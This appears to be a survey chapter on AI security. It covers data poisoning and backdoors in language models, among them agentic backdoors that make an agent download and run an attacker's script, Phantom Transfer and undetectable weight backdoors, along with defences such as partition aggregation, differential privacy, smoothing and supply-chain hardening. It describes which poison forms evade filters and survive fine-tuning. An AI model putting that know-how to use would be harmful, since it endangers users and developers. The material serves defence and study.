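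The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset, whereas reaching 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The same number may work on larger models because they learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text in their training data.

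This result casts doubt on one piece of the agencies' advice, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. The guidance limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents among billions of words are surely few, and 20 times more clean data did not help. Clean data was more effective when it came after the poison. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German on a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

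Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with leading models. Developers also train a pretrained model further before they release it, and the study did not show that its gibberish backdoor would survive this. When the team trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost vanished from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This test favoured the defence, though, because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a real developer would not know what that was.

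### Getting the poison in

An attacker also has to get the documents into somebody's dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments under web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in archived pages with poisoned text and put the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for format, language and quality:

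0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Planting text in online advertisements did not work because the crawler does not capture it.

The comments in this test were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study were far longer and mostly gibberish, so the results do not establish that 190,000 comments can plant a backdoor. Having a model rewrite web text before training removes gibberish poison but leaves about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. A plausible opinion, such as a preference for Airbus over Boeing, is therefore the easiest poison to get into training data.

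### Does it survive later training?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

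Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models to act as agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change the script at any time. The poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and the three later stages of training used only clean data.

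One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type without the attacker's help. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
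|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack succeeds less often in a single try, but an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who tested only their abilities would not notice the poisoning.

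The success rate depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger produced a success rate of only 3.2%. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns such a rule as a fact about the world and that clean fine-tuning never corrects it. Prose is also harder to filter out than fake conversations.

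The study is more reassuring about the number of documents. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. It therefore seems that 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, but not enough for every behaviour.

The two studies may disagree about the effect of model size because they planted different behaviours. A mild preference between two companies competes with everything else the model learns about them, whereas clean data rarely bears on a rule about one kind of file path. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, so the trend in the largest models is still unknown.

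### Poison in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and usually private, but outside contractors write some of the examples, and an attacker could be one of those contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for their attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 examples of refusals, or about 90, was enough for a success rate above 90%.

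In that second experiment, later training on clean pairs of better and worse answers disabled the backdoor. The same kind of training barely affected the agents' backdoor, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%. A likely explanation is that the clean pairs taught models to refuse harmful requests. This contradicted a backdoor that suppressed refusals, but the pairs contained nothing about file paths.

A careful reader could find traces of all these attacks in the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to design one that left no such traces. They told a model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers were short and bland, like "59°" for a temperature conversion. After fine-tuning on the filtered answers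 from the model told to love Reagan, with a tenth removed at random as a control, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its replies to questions about its favourites. The figure was still 60% when another model paraphrased every answer before fine-tuning, though for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini paraphrasing cut it from 78% to 24%.

In most of these experiments the entire dataset was poisoned, which would be hard for an attacker to achieve. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Diluting the poison with clean data, as the agencies advise, should therefore help against this attack, even though it failed against the gibberish backdoor.

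Recent work raises doubts about subliminal learning, the effect behind Phantom Transfer, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data such as number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appears only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, and disappears with full fine-tuning. The effect also depends on context. A model that learned to like wolves named them in about 50% of its answers when the opening instruction matched the one in training, but in 13% when there was no instruction, compared with 9% before training. Phantom Transfer seems more robust because it passes between unrelated models, but Nief and colleagues worked with number sequences, so their results do not establish how much Phantom Transfer depends on the training method.

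Provenance could help detect this attack. The bland answers contain no visible sign of it, but an accurate record of how the teacher model produced them would include the instruction to love Ronald Reagan.

### A defence with a proof

Filters have to recognise poison, and attackers can learn what they look for. Deep partition aggregation avoids the problem by limiting how much any one example can influence the result. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed it for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. It works as follows:

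1. Hash each training example and use the hash to assign it to one of k groups. Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding one does not move the others.
2. Train a separate classifier on each group, with a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
3. For a new input, let all k classifiers vote, and break ties in favour of the label with the lower number.

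An inserted example lands in one group, so it can corrupt only one classifier. Suppose label A wins with n_A votes and label B comes second with n_B. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for A into a vote for B. After p insertions, A has at least n_A − p votes and B has at most n_B + p. A still wins if

n_A − p ≥ n_B + p + t

where t is 0 if A wins ties and 1 if B does. Solving for p and rounding down gives

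p ≤ ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to each rival, and the smallest answer counts.

In a vote by 250 classifiers on a road sign, "stop" (label 1) gets 160 votes, "speed limit" (label 2) gets 70, and "yield" (label 3) gets 20. "Stop" wins ties, so the vote tolerates (160 − 70) / 2 = 45 inserted training examples. With 45 insertions, the worst result is a tie at 115 votes each, which "stop" wins, but with 46 it could lose by 114 to 116. Altering an existing example can affect two classifiers instead of one, because the altered version may hash to a different group, so the vote tolerates only 22 alterations.

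The proof does not depend on what the poison looks like. It also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on classifiers trained on clean data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

This method reduces accuracy because each classifier learns from only part of the data. If 50,000 training images are split into 250 groups, each classifier learns from 200. With more groups there are more votes, so an attacker may have to change more of them to alter the result, but the classifiers are also weaker and disagree more, which narrows the winning margin. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are much harder to classify, they could guarantee it against nine.

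Training all k classifiers takes about as much computation as training one classifier of the same size on all the data, because each example is used to train only one of them. Running the system takes k times as much computation as running a single classifier, because every input must go through all k.

Splitting the training data among models that vote on the output looks unworkable for language models. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if all of them would otherwise agree, because the documents could switch 250 votes. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, whereas the full dataset is enough for one of 13 billion. All 500 models would also have to vote on every output token.

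*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces a successor, Finite Aggregation, which improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several classifiers but requires more training. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that they use the learning procedure that needs the least data.

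### Auditing data that somebody else holds

Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which one state checks the training data of another that may be cheating. Most of the audits they propose would also work for a company's customers or a regulator.

Frequency analysis compares the statistics of a dataset, such as how often each token occurs, with what is normal for that kind of data. Clean data can look abnormal if it comes from an unusual region or a new method of generating text, and poisoned data can look normal. When Draganov and colleagues ran a word-frequency check on their poisoned datasets, it flagged 4% to 5% of the examples. It also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, so it did little better than chance.

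To trace training data, an auditor asks the developer to show where a random sample of it came from, perhaps by pointing to its position in a well-known public dataset or naming the company that supplied it. But somebody may have poisoned the public dataset, or the supplier may be an accomplice. The auditor could insist on public datasets so old that nobody could have planned the violation that far ahead, but this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

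A capable AI model can also read the data and look for anything suspicious. This catches poison with visible content. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, GPT-5.1-mini flagged every example that contained a strange trigger word, but at most 5.8% of the examples from the Phantom Transfer attack, even with a full description of the attack. The test was somewhat biased against the model, because the attackers had already used the same model to remove suspicious examples. A real attacker could do that too if the auditor's model is publicly available. The researchers also trained a classifier on actual samples of the poison. The attackers had not used this classifier to filter their examples, yet it stopped only one of four attacks.

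Because audits may improve, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping material for later inspection. This could deter violations that would take a long time to benefit the violator. A Merkle root recorded during training would let a later auditor confirm that the data has not changed since.

### What a signature on a dataset shows

A curator's signature on a web crawl protects only against changes made after signing. If the crawl already contained 250 poisoned documents, the signature will still be valid and the customer will receive all 250. If the curator signed hashes of the images, the signature also protects against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces the images hosted there.

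The NSA advises customers to demand that suppliers formally certify their data as free from known compromised material. This gives customers someone to hold responsible, but the certification does not cover poisoned data that nobody has found yet. A signature on the data also does not show that a developer trained a model on that data, or only on that data, and neither does a signature on the finished model.

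Signatures are most useful after somebody discovers the poison. A developer that has kept signed records of every version of the dataset can find out when the poisoned documents arrived, who approved them and which models it has to retrain.

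## Learning algorithms: privacy, robustness and hidden backdoors

A learning algorithm can limit what a model reveals about its training data and how far a small change to an input can alter the model's output. These limits are mathematical, so they hold on any machine that runs the algorithm faithfully. But no algorithm protects a customer from a trainer who only pretends to use it. In 2022, four cryptographers proved that such a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

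### What isolation leaves exposed

Even a flawless TEE would not by itself protect the scans on which the hospital trains a model, because the model's answers can leak information about them. Oualha describes two kinds of attack that recover training data, or facts about it, from a trained model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which reveals a diagnosis if every record came from a cancer ward. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the records themselves. People with rare conditions are easy targets because models tend to memorise unusual examples.

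Differential privacy limits both attacks by making sure that no single record matters much. Take any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and let M be the training algorithm, which makes some random choices. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The δ allows for rare exceptions and should be tiny.

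The parameter ε limits how confident an attacker can become about whether a patient's scan was in the data. If he starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and we ignore δ, studying the model can raise his confidence to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8. At ε = 8 the guarantee is close to worthless in theory, though real attacks usually do much less well than the worst case.

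The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the weights. Even the answers to a million questions reveal no more about a record than the bound allows, so the hospital doesn't have to count questions to protect its patients.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual method changes the ordinary training step in a few places:

1. Draw a random batch of examples, giving each the same small chance of selection.
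2. For each example separately, compute the gradient g, the direction and size of the change that this example calls for.
3. Clip it. If g is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result, add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

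Suppose a model with two parameters is trained with clipping threshold C = 1 and noise multiplier σ = 1, and a batch of four examples produces the gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0), (0, −0.5) and (−0.4, 0.3). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The others are shorter than 1 and stay the same. The clipped gradients add up to (0.8, 0.6). If the random draws are −0.4 and 0.6, the noisy sum is (0.4, 1.2), and dividing by four gives (0.1, 0.3). Ordinary training would have used (0.8, 0.95), mostly because of the first example. After clipping, removing any one example changes the sum by at most 1, which is about the size of the noise.

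In this toy batch, the noise is much larger than the signal. Averaged over half a million examples, the same noise would be 125,000 times smaller, so private training needs very large batches. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, and their main advice is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual.

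Adding up the ε of every step is the simplest way to track the budget, but it would quickly exhaust any sensible budget. Better accounting methods give a much lower proven total because they take into account that batches are chosen at random, and a step can reveal little about an example that was probably not in its batch.

### VaultGemma, and the price of privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters. According to its model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, it was then the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier (σ) of 0.614.

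The report compares VaultGemma with a recent Google model of similar size and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-e) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
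| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. In return, VaultGemma seems to have memorised nothing. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some passages.

However, the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Sinha and McKenna explain in the announcement, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but may well learn one that occurs in many. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven sequences, ε adds up to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee gives that document almost no protection. A hospital would do better to treat all of a patient's records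 as one unit, though this would require more noise.

No larger privately pretrained model seems to have followed VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma. Sinha's June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), used the same example. Private fine-tuning takes less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, so anything the model memorised in pretraining stays in it.

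Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also reduce accuracy substantially. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model, on classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model scored 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.2% after private fine-tuning with ε = 3, when guessing would give about 33%. Relaxing the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised the score only to 48.3%.

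Private models also seem to make more things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write new ones. On AI topics too new for the original model to know, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure for the untuned model was 32.9%, so the model had learned almost nothing reliable at ε = 8, the stricter privacy setting. Where the private model had failed to learn facts, it wrote false ones instead of leaving them out. The differences are modest, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these topics, though human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

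A customer who accepts these drawbacks still can't confirm from the weights that the developer added the noise. *JAX-Privacy* warns that correct implementations are hard to write and audit.

### Training on data that stays where it is

Hospitals that are not allowed to pool their scans can use federated learning. A central computer, the aggregator, sends the current model to each hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own scans and returns only the change to the weights, called an update. The aggregator averages the updates, sends out the new model and repeats the process.

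The updates can reveal the scans even though the scans themselves are never shared. Oualha describes an attack that starts with random dummy data and adjusts it until its gradients match those in the victim's update. By then, the dummy data looks like the original.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the aggregator. Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, have the updates 5, 2 and 4. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B pick 30, A and C pick 7, and B and C pick 12. Then A sends 5 + 30 + 7 = 42, B sends 2 − 30 + 12 = −16, and C sends 4 − 7 − 12 = −15. Each message looks random, but they add up to 11, the correct total. Real systems do this for every weight, with much larger random numbers, and need a way to recover when a hospital drops out partway through and the random numbers it shared no longer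 cancel.

The total can still reveal something about a patient, so the hospitals may add noise as well. Because masking hides individual updates, it also prevents the aggregator from spotting malicious ones.

In *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues propose running both the aggregator and the hospitals' training code in TEEs. Approved code can then examine each update without any person seeing it, and a hospital cannot skip the training or send back an altered result. Each hospital also commits to its dataset beforehand with a Merkle root, and the TEE checks the data against the root as it reads. A dishonest hospital can still contribute bad data, but it has to choose that data before it sees how training goes. In a small image-recognition test, whose results Guo and colleagues call initial, the protections reduced training speed by 5%. The checks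 slowed reading by up to 40%, so a job with far more data to read might slow down more.

### How hardware can undo the noise

The law behind the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing medical data, requires researchers to process sensitive records in a secure environment and release only anonymised results. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) found in *MammothDP* that using a TEE for the processing and differential privacy for the release is not a complete solution.

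Differential privacy's guarantee covers the finished model but not how long training takes. Kirschte and colleagues trained collections of decision trees with ε = 0.1 on datasets of three records, with and without a fourth. From the run time alone, an attacker could recognise 29% of the runs with the fourth record while wrongly flagging 0.2% of the runs without it. At the same error rate, the finished model would let the attacker recognise only about 0.22%. The leak should be much smaller in a realistic dataset, where one record adds little to the computation, but ε = 0.1 allows only a very small leak.

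Researchers rewrote a program so that its timing and memory access no longer depend on the contents of the records it processes. They could not hide the number of records, because each additional record adds processing time, so they proved a limit on how much information that difference reveals.

An operator can also restore an old copy of the TEE's saved state and run the same job again, which is a failure of freshness. Each run draws new noise, so averaging 100 results makes the noise ten times smaller. An earlier defence, ElephantDP, withheld the repeated results but still computed them, so the operator could time every run, whereas MammothDP prevents the repeated computation from starting.

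Tuning can also weaken privacy. Developers normally try many settings and keep the best, and doing this privately can double or triple the ε. MammothDP uses only values that already contain noise to determine when to stop adding trees, so it does this without increasing ε. It predicts less accurately than it would with ideal settings, but more accurately than with a number of trees fixed in advance. The system handles tables of data, not language models, so the trade-offs of taking the same care with a large neural network are still unknown.

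### Guarantees against altered inputs

Attackers can often make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Many defences against this have failed once somebody tried a better attack, but randomized smoothing comes with a proof that changes below a certain size won't alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the top answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image smaller than

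R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The proof works because a small shift of the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the votes can't change much. Without further knowledge of f, nobody can prove a larger radius.

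With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were correct and provably stable for 37% of images at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The noise also lowered their accuracy on unaltered images, to 57% and 44% respectively. A large sticker or a rotation would usually exceed these radii.

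Language models are harder to protect because Gaussian noise isn't well defined for text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules), changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once enough characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found it false. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate never reached zero. On Llama 2, it was about 4% after six changes.

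The replacement guarantee is a probability that depends on this measured rate. It assumes the attacker does not adapt to the defence. A new kind of jailbreak would also need new measurements. It is much weaker than the guarantee for images, which covers every possible change up to a certain size.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Even for images, smoothing guarantees only that the answer is stable, so it can still be wrong. A trainer who wants a particular image misclassified can also corrupt the answers for all nearby images, and smoothing will then return the wrong answer.

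Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that a dishonest trainer can do much more harm by hiding a backdoor in the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank ever finding out. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor.

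The first backdoor works on any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a routine that checks whether part of each application is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the routine overrides the model's decision. Only the company has the private key, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model behaves differently. This assumes only that secure signatures exist. However, an expert who inspects the model's internals might notice the routine.

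The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that multiplies the input x by many vectors g of random weights, computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for each, and learns only how to combine the results. The company picks a secret vector s and draws its "random" weights so that g·s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

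cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every term changes sign, so the decision flips. Telling these weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that new encryption standards also rely on. The company can use exactly the algorithm and data the bank specified and tamper only with the random numbers.

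This construction only covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than today's models. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can also subtract one from the other and obtain s. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that people without the secret can find even stronger manipulations of these networks, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

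Later work has removed some of these limits. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers by hiding a faint pattern under random noise in the weights. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The paper proves that nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise, assuming that a well-studied statistical problem, finding a sparse pattern in noise, is hard. Someone with the original weights could still see that they had changed, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 method to modern image classifiers in another way.

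Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor is undetectable, within a small margin of error, even with unlimited computing power. It requires a deep network whose first layer has fixed random weights. The owner can make the model process two very different inputs almost identically, but cannot fully control its output.

For language models, the results are further from practice. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers them in theory, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to use. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only by labelling poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If a model can learn from the examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can train her own model to recognize them too. She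 still needs some triggers, though, and the proof does not cover a trainer who can edit weights or choose the random numbers.

### Removing what nobody can see

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes countering backdoors without first detecting them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. For example, a program meant to add numbers modulo n might give wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Instead of requesting x + y directly, a user can pick a random u, request x + u and y − u, and then have the program add the two results. Each request looks random, so an attacker gains nothing by having corrupted the answer to x + y. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

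The method works only if the right answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the input. Nobody knows such a pattern for loan decisions, let alone for conversation. Further training is easier to apply but unreliable. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, it weakened some backdoors and left others working. The 2022 paper shows how to build a network that further training does not change.

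Testing a finished model therefore can't replace evidence about how it was made. The bank needs proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and that the random numbers were generated honestly. The bank could supply these numbers itself, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. This protects the bank only if it knows which algorithm to ask for. If it also relies on the company to design the training method, it may receive a valid proof that the company ran a malicious algorithm.

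## The software stack: supply chain, isolation and verified code

A bank and its supplier may agree on how to train a loan model, but the algorithm has to run as a program. That program calls libraries, which rely on an operating system, which in turn relies on firmware. Strangers wrote most of this code, and anyone who can alter part of it may be able to steal the model or change its answers without changing the algorithm.

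### From the firmware up to the model file

| Layer | Its job | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the machine and its devices | Survive a reinstallation and tamper with everything that loads later |
| Hypervisor | Divides a server into virtual machines | Read or alter any ordinary virtual machine on the server |
| Operating system | Manages memory, files and programs | Copy weights and prompts out of any program's memory |
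| Drivers | Pass work to the GPU and other devices | Read or change data on its way to the GPU, usually with the operating system's own privileges |
| Container | Bundles a program with its libraries and separates it from its neighbours | Slip in an altered library, or break out to the neighbours |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Does the arithmetic of training and inference | Change the weights during training, or save a copy |
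| Serving software | Receives prompts and returns answers | Log prompts, swap the model, steal passwords for other services |
| Model file | Stores the weights | Plant a backdoor and, in some formats, run any program |

A confidential virtual machine removes the hypervisor and the host's operating system from the trusted computing base. The customer's operating system, drivers, framework and serving software stay in it because they run inside the protected memory. A malicious library there can read prompts as easily as on an ordinary server. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) mentions a November 2026 incident at Phala, which runs models in TEEs, in which an attacker could read users' requests although the hardware worked as designed.

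### Model files that run code

Many PyTorch model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add an instruction that steals the user's cloud passwords when the user loads the file. The weights may still load normally, so the user may not notice the theft.

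The safetensors format, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has no place for instructions. The file starts with a header that lists the number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest is raw numbers. For example, an entry might record that a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers occupies the first 33,554,432 bytes after the header. The loader copies those bytes into memory without executing anything. PyTorch still uses pickle, but since version 2.6, released in early 2025, it refuses by default to load files that call functions outside a short approved list.

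Neither change makes the weights trustworthy. A backdoored model in safetensors format loads safely but still misbehaves. Some models also come with Python code for an unusual design, and a user who agrees to run that code again risks running malicious code.

### Three compromises in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use more than 100 language models through one interface. Its users often give it their passwords for several AI services, which makes it an attractive target.

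On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site for installing Python libraries. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month and lists cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among the malware's targets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* links the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, which was probably how the attackers got in. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it installs preset versions of its components instead of the latest ones. By August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of automated build systems.

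In May, attackers in a coordinated campaign put malware into over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One was the library for using models from the French company Mistral, and the malware ran as soon as a program imported the library. LiteLLM was safe this time because its code contacts Mistral's service directly, without loading the library.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes separate repositories for testing and release, publishing without long-lived passwords, and signatures on all container images. An attacker still got through in October. LiteLLM (2026) traced the attack to a configuration file containing a master key, which went into a public repository on May 27. The company soon removed the file but never revoked the key.

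On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents. The tool held an access token with full owner permissions on LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. With this token, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious repository. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" the malware, in the company's words.

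PyPI hosted a malicious version of LiteLLM for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, and within four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Downloads overstate the number of victims because one company's automated systems may install a package many times. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October.

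### Signing a model or a dataset

The October signature was genuine, so checking it would not have helped anyone. Signatures do stop people who alter a file after its release, which is the more common worry with models that pass through public sharing sites. Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, works like this:

1. The developer's computer hashes the file.
2. It signs the hash with a private key.
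3. The developer logs in with an ordinary account, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to the key.
4. The signature goes into a public log that allows additions but no deletions, so a company can watch for signatures in its name that it never made.
5. Whoever loads the file hashes it again and checks the result against the signature, the identity and the log.

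In November, LiteLLM switched to "keyless" signing, which replaces the stored key with a temporary one for each release. There is no longer a long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the whole pipeline could probably still obtain a valid signature.

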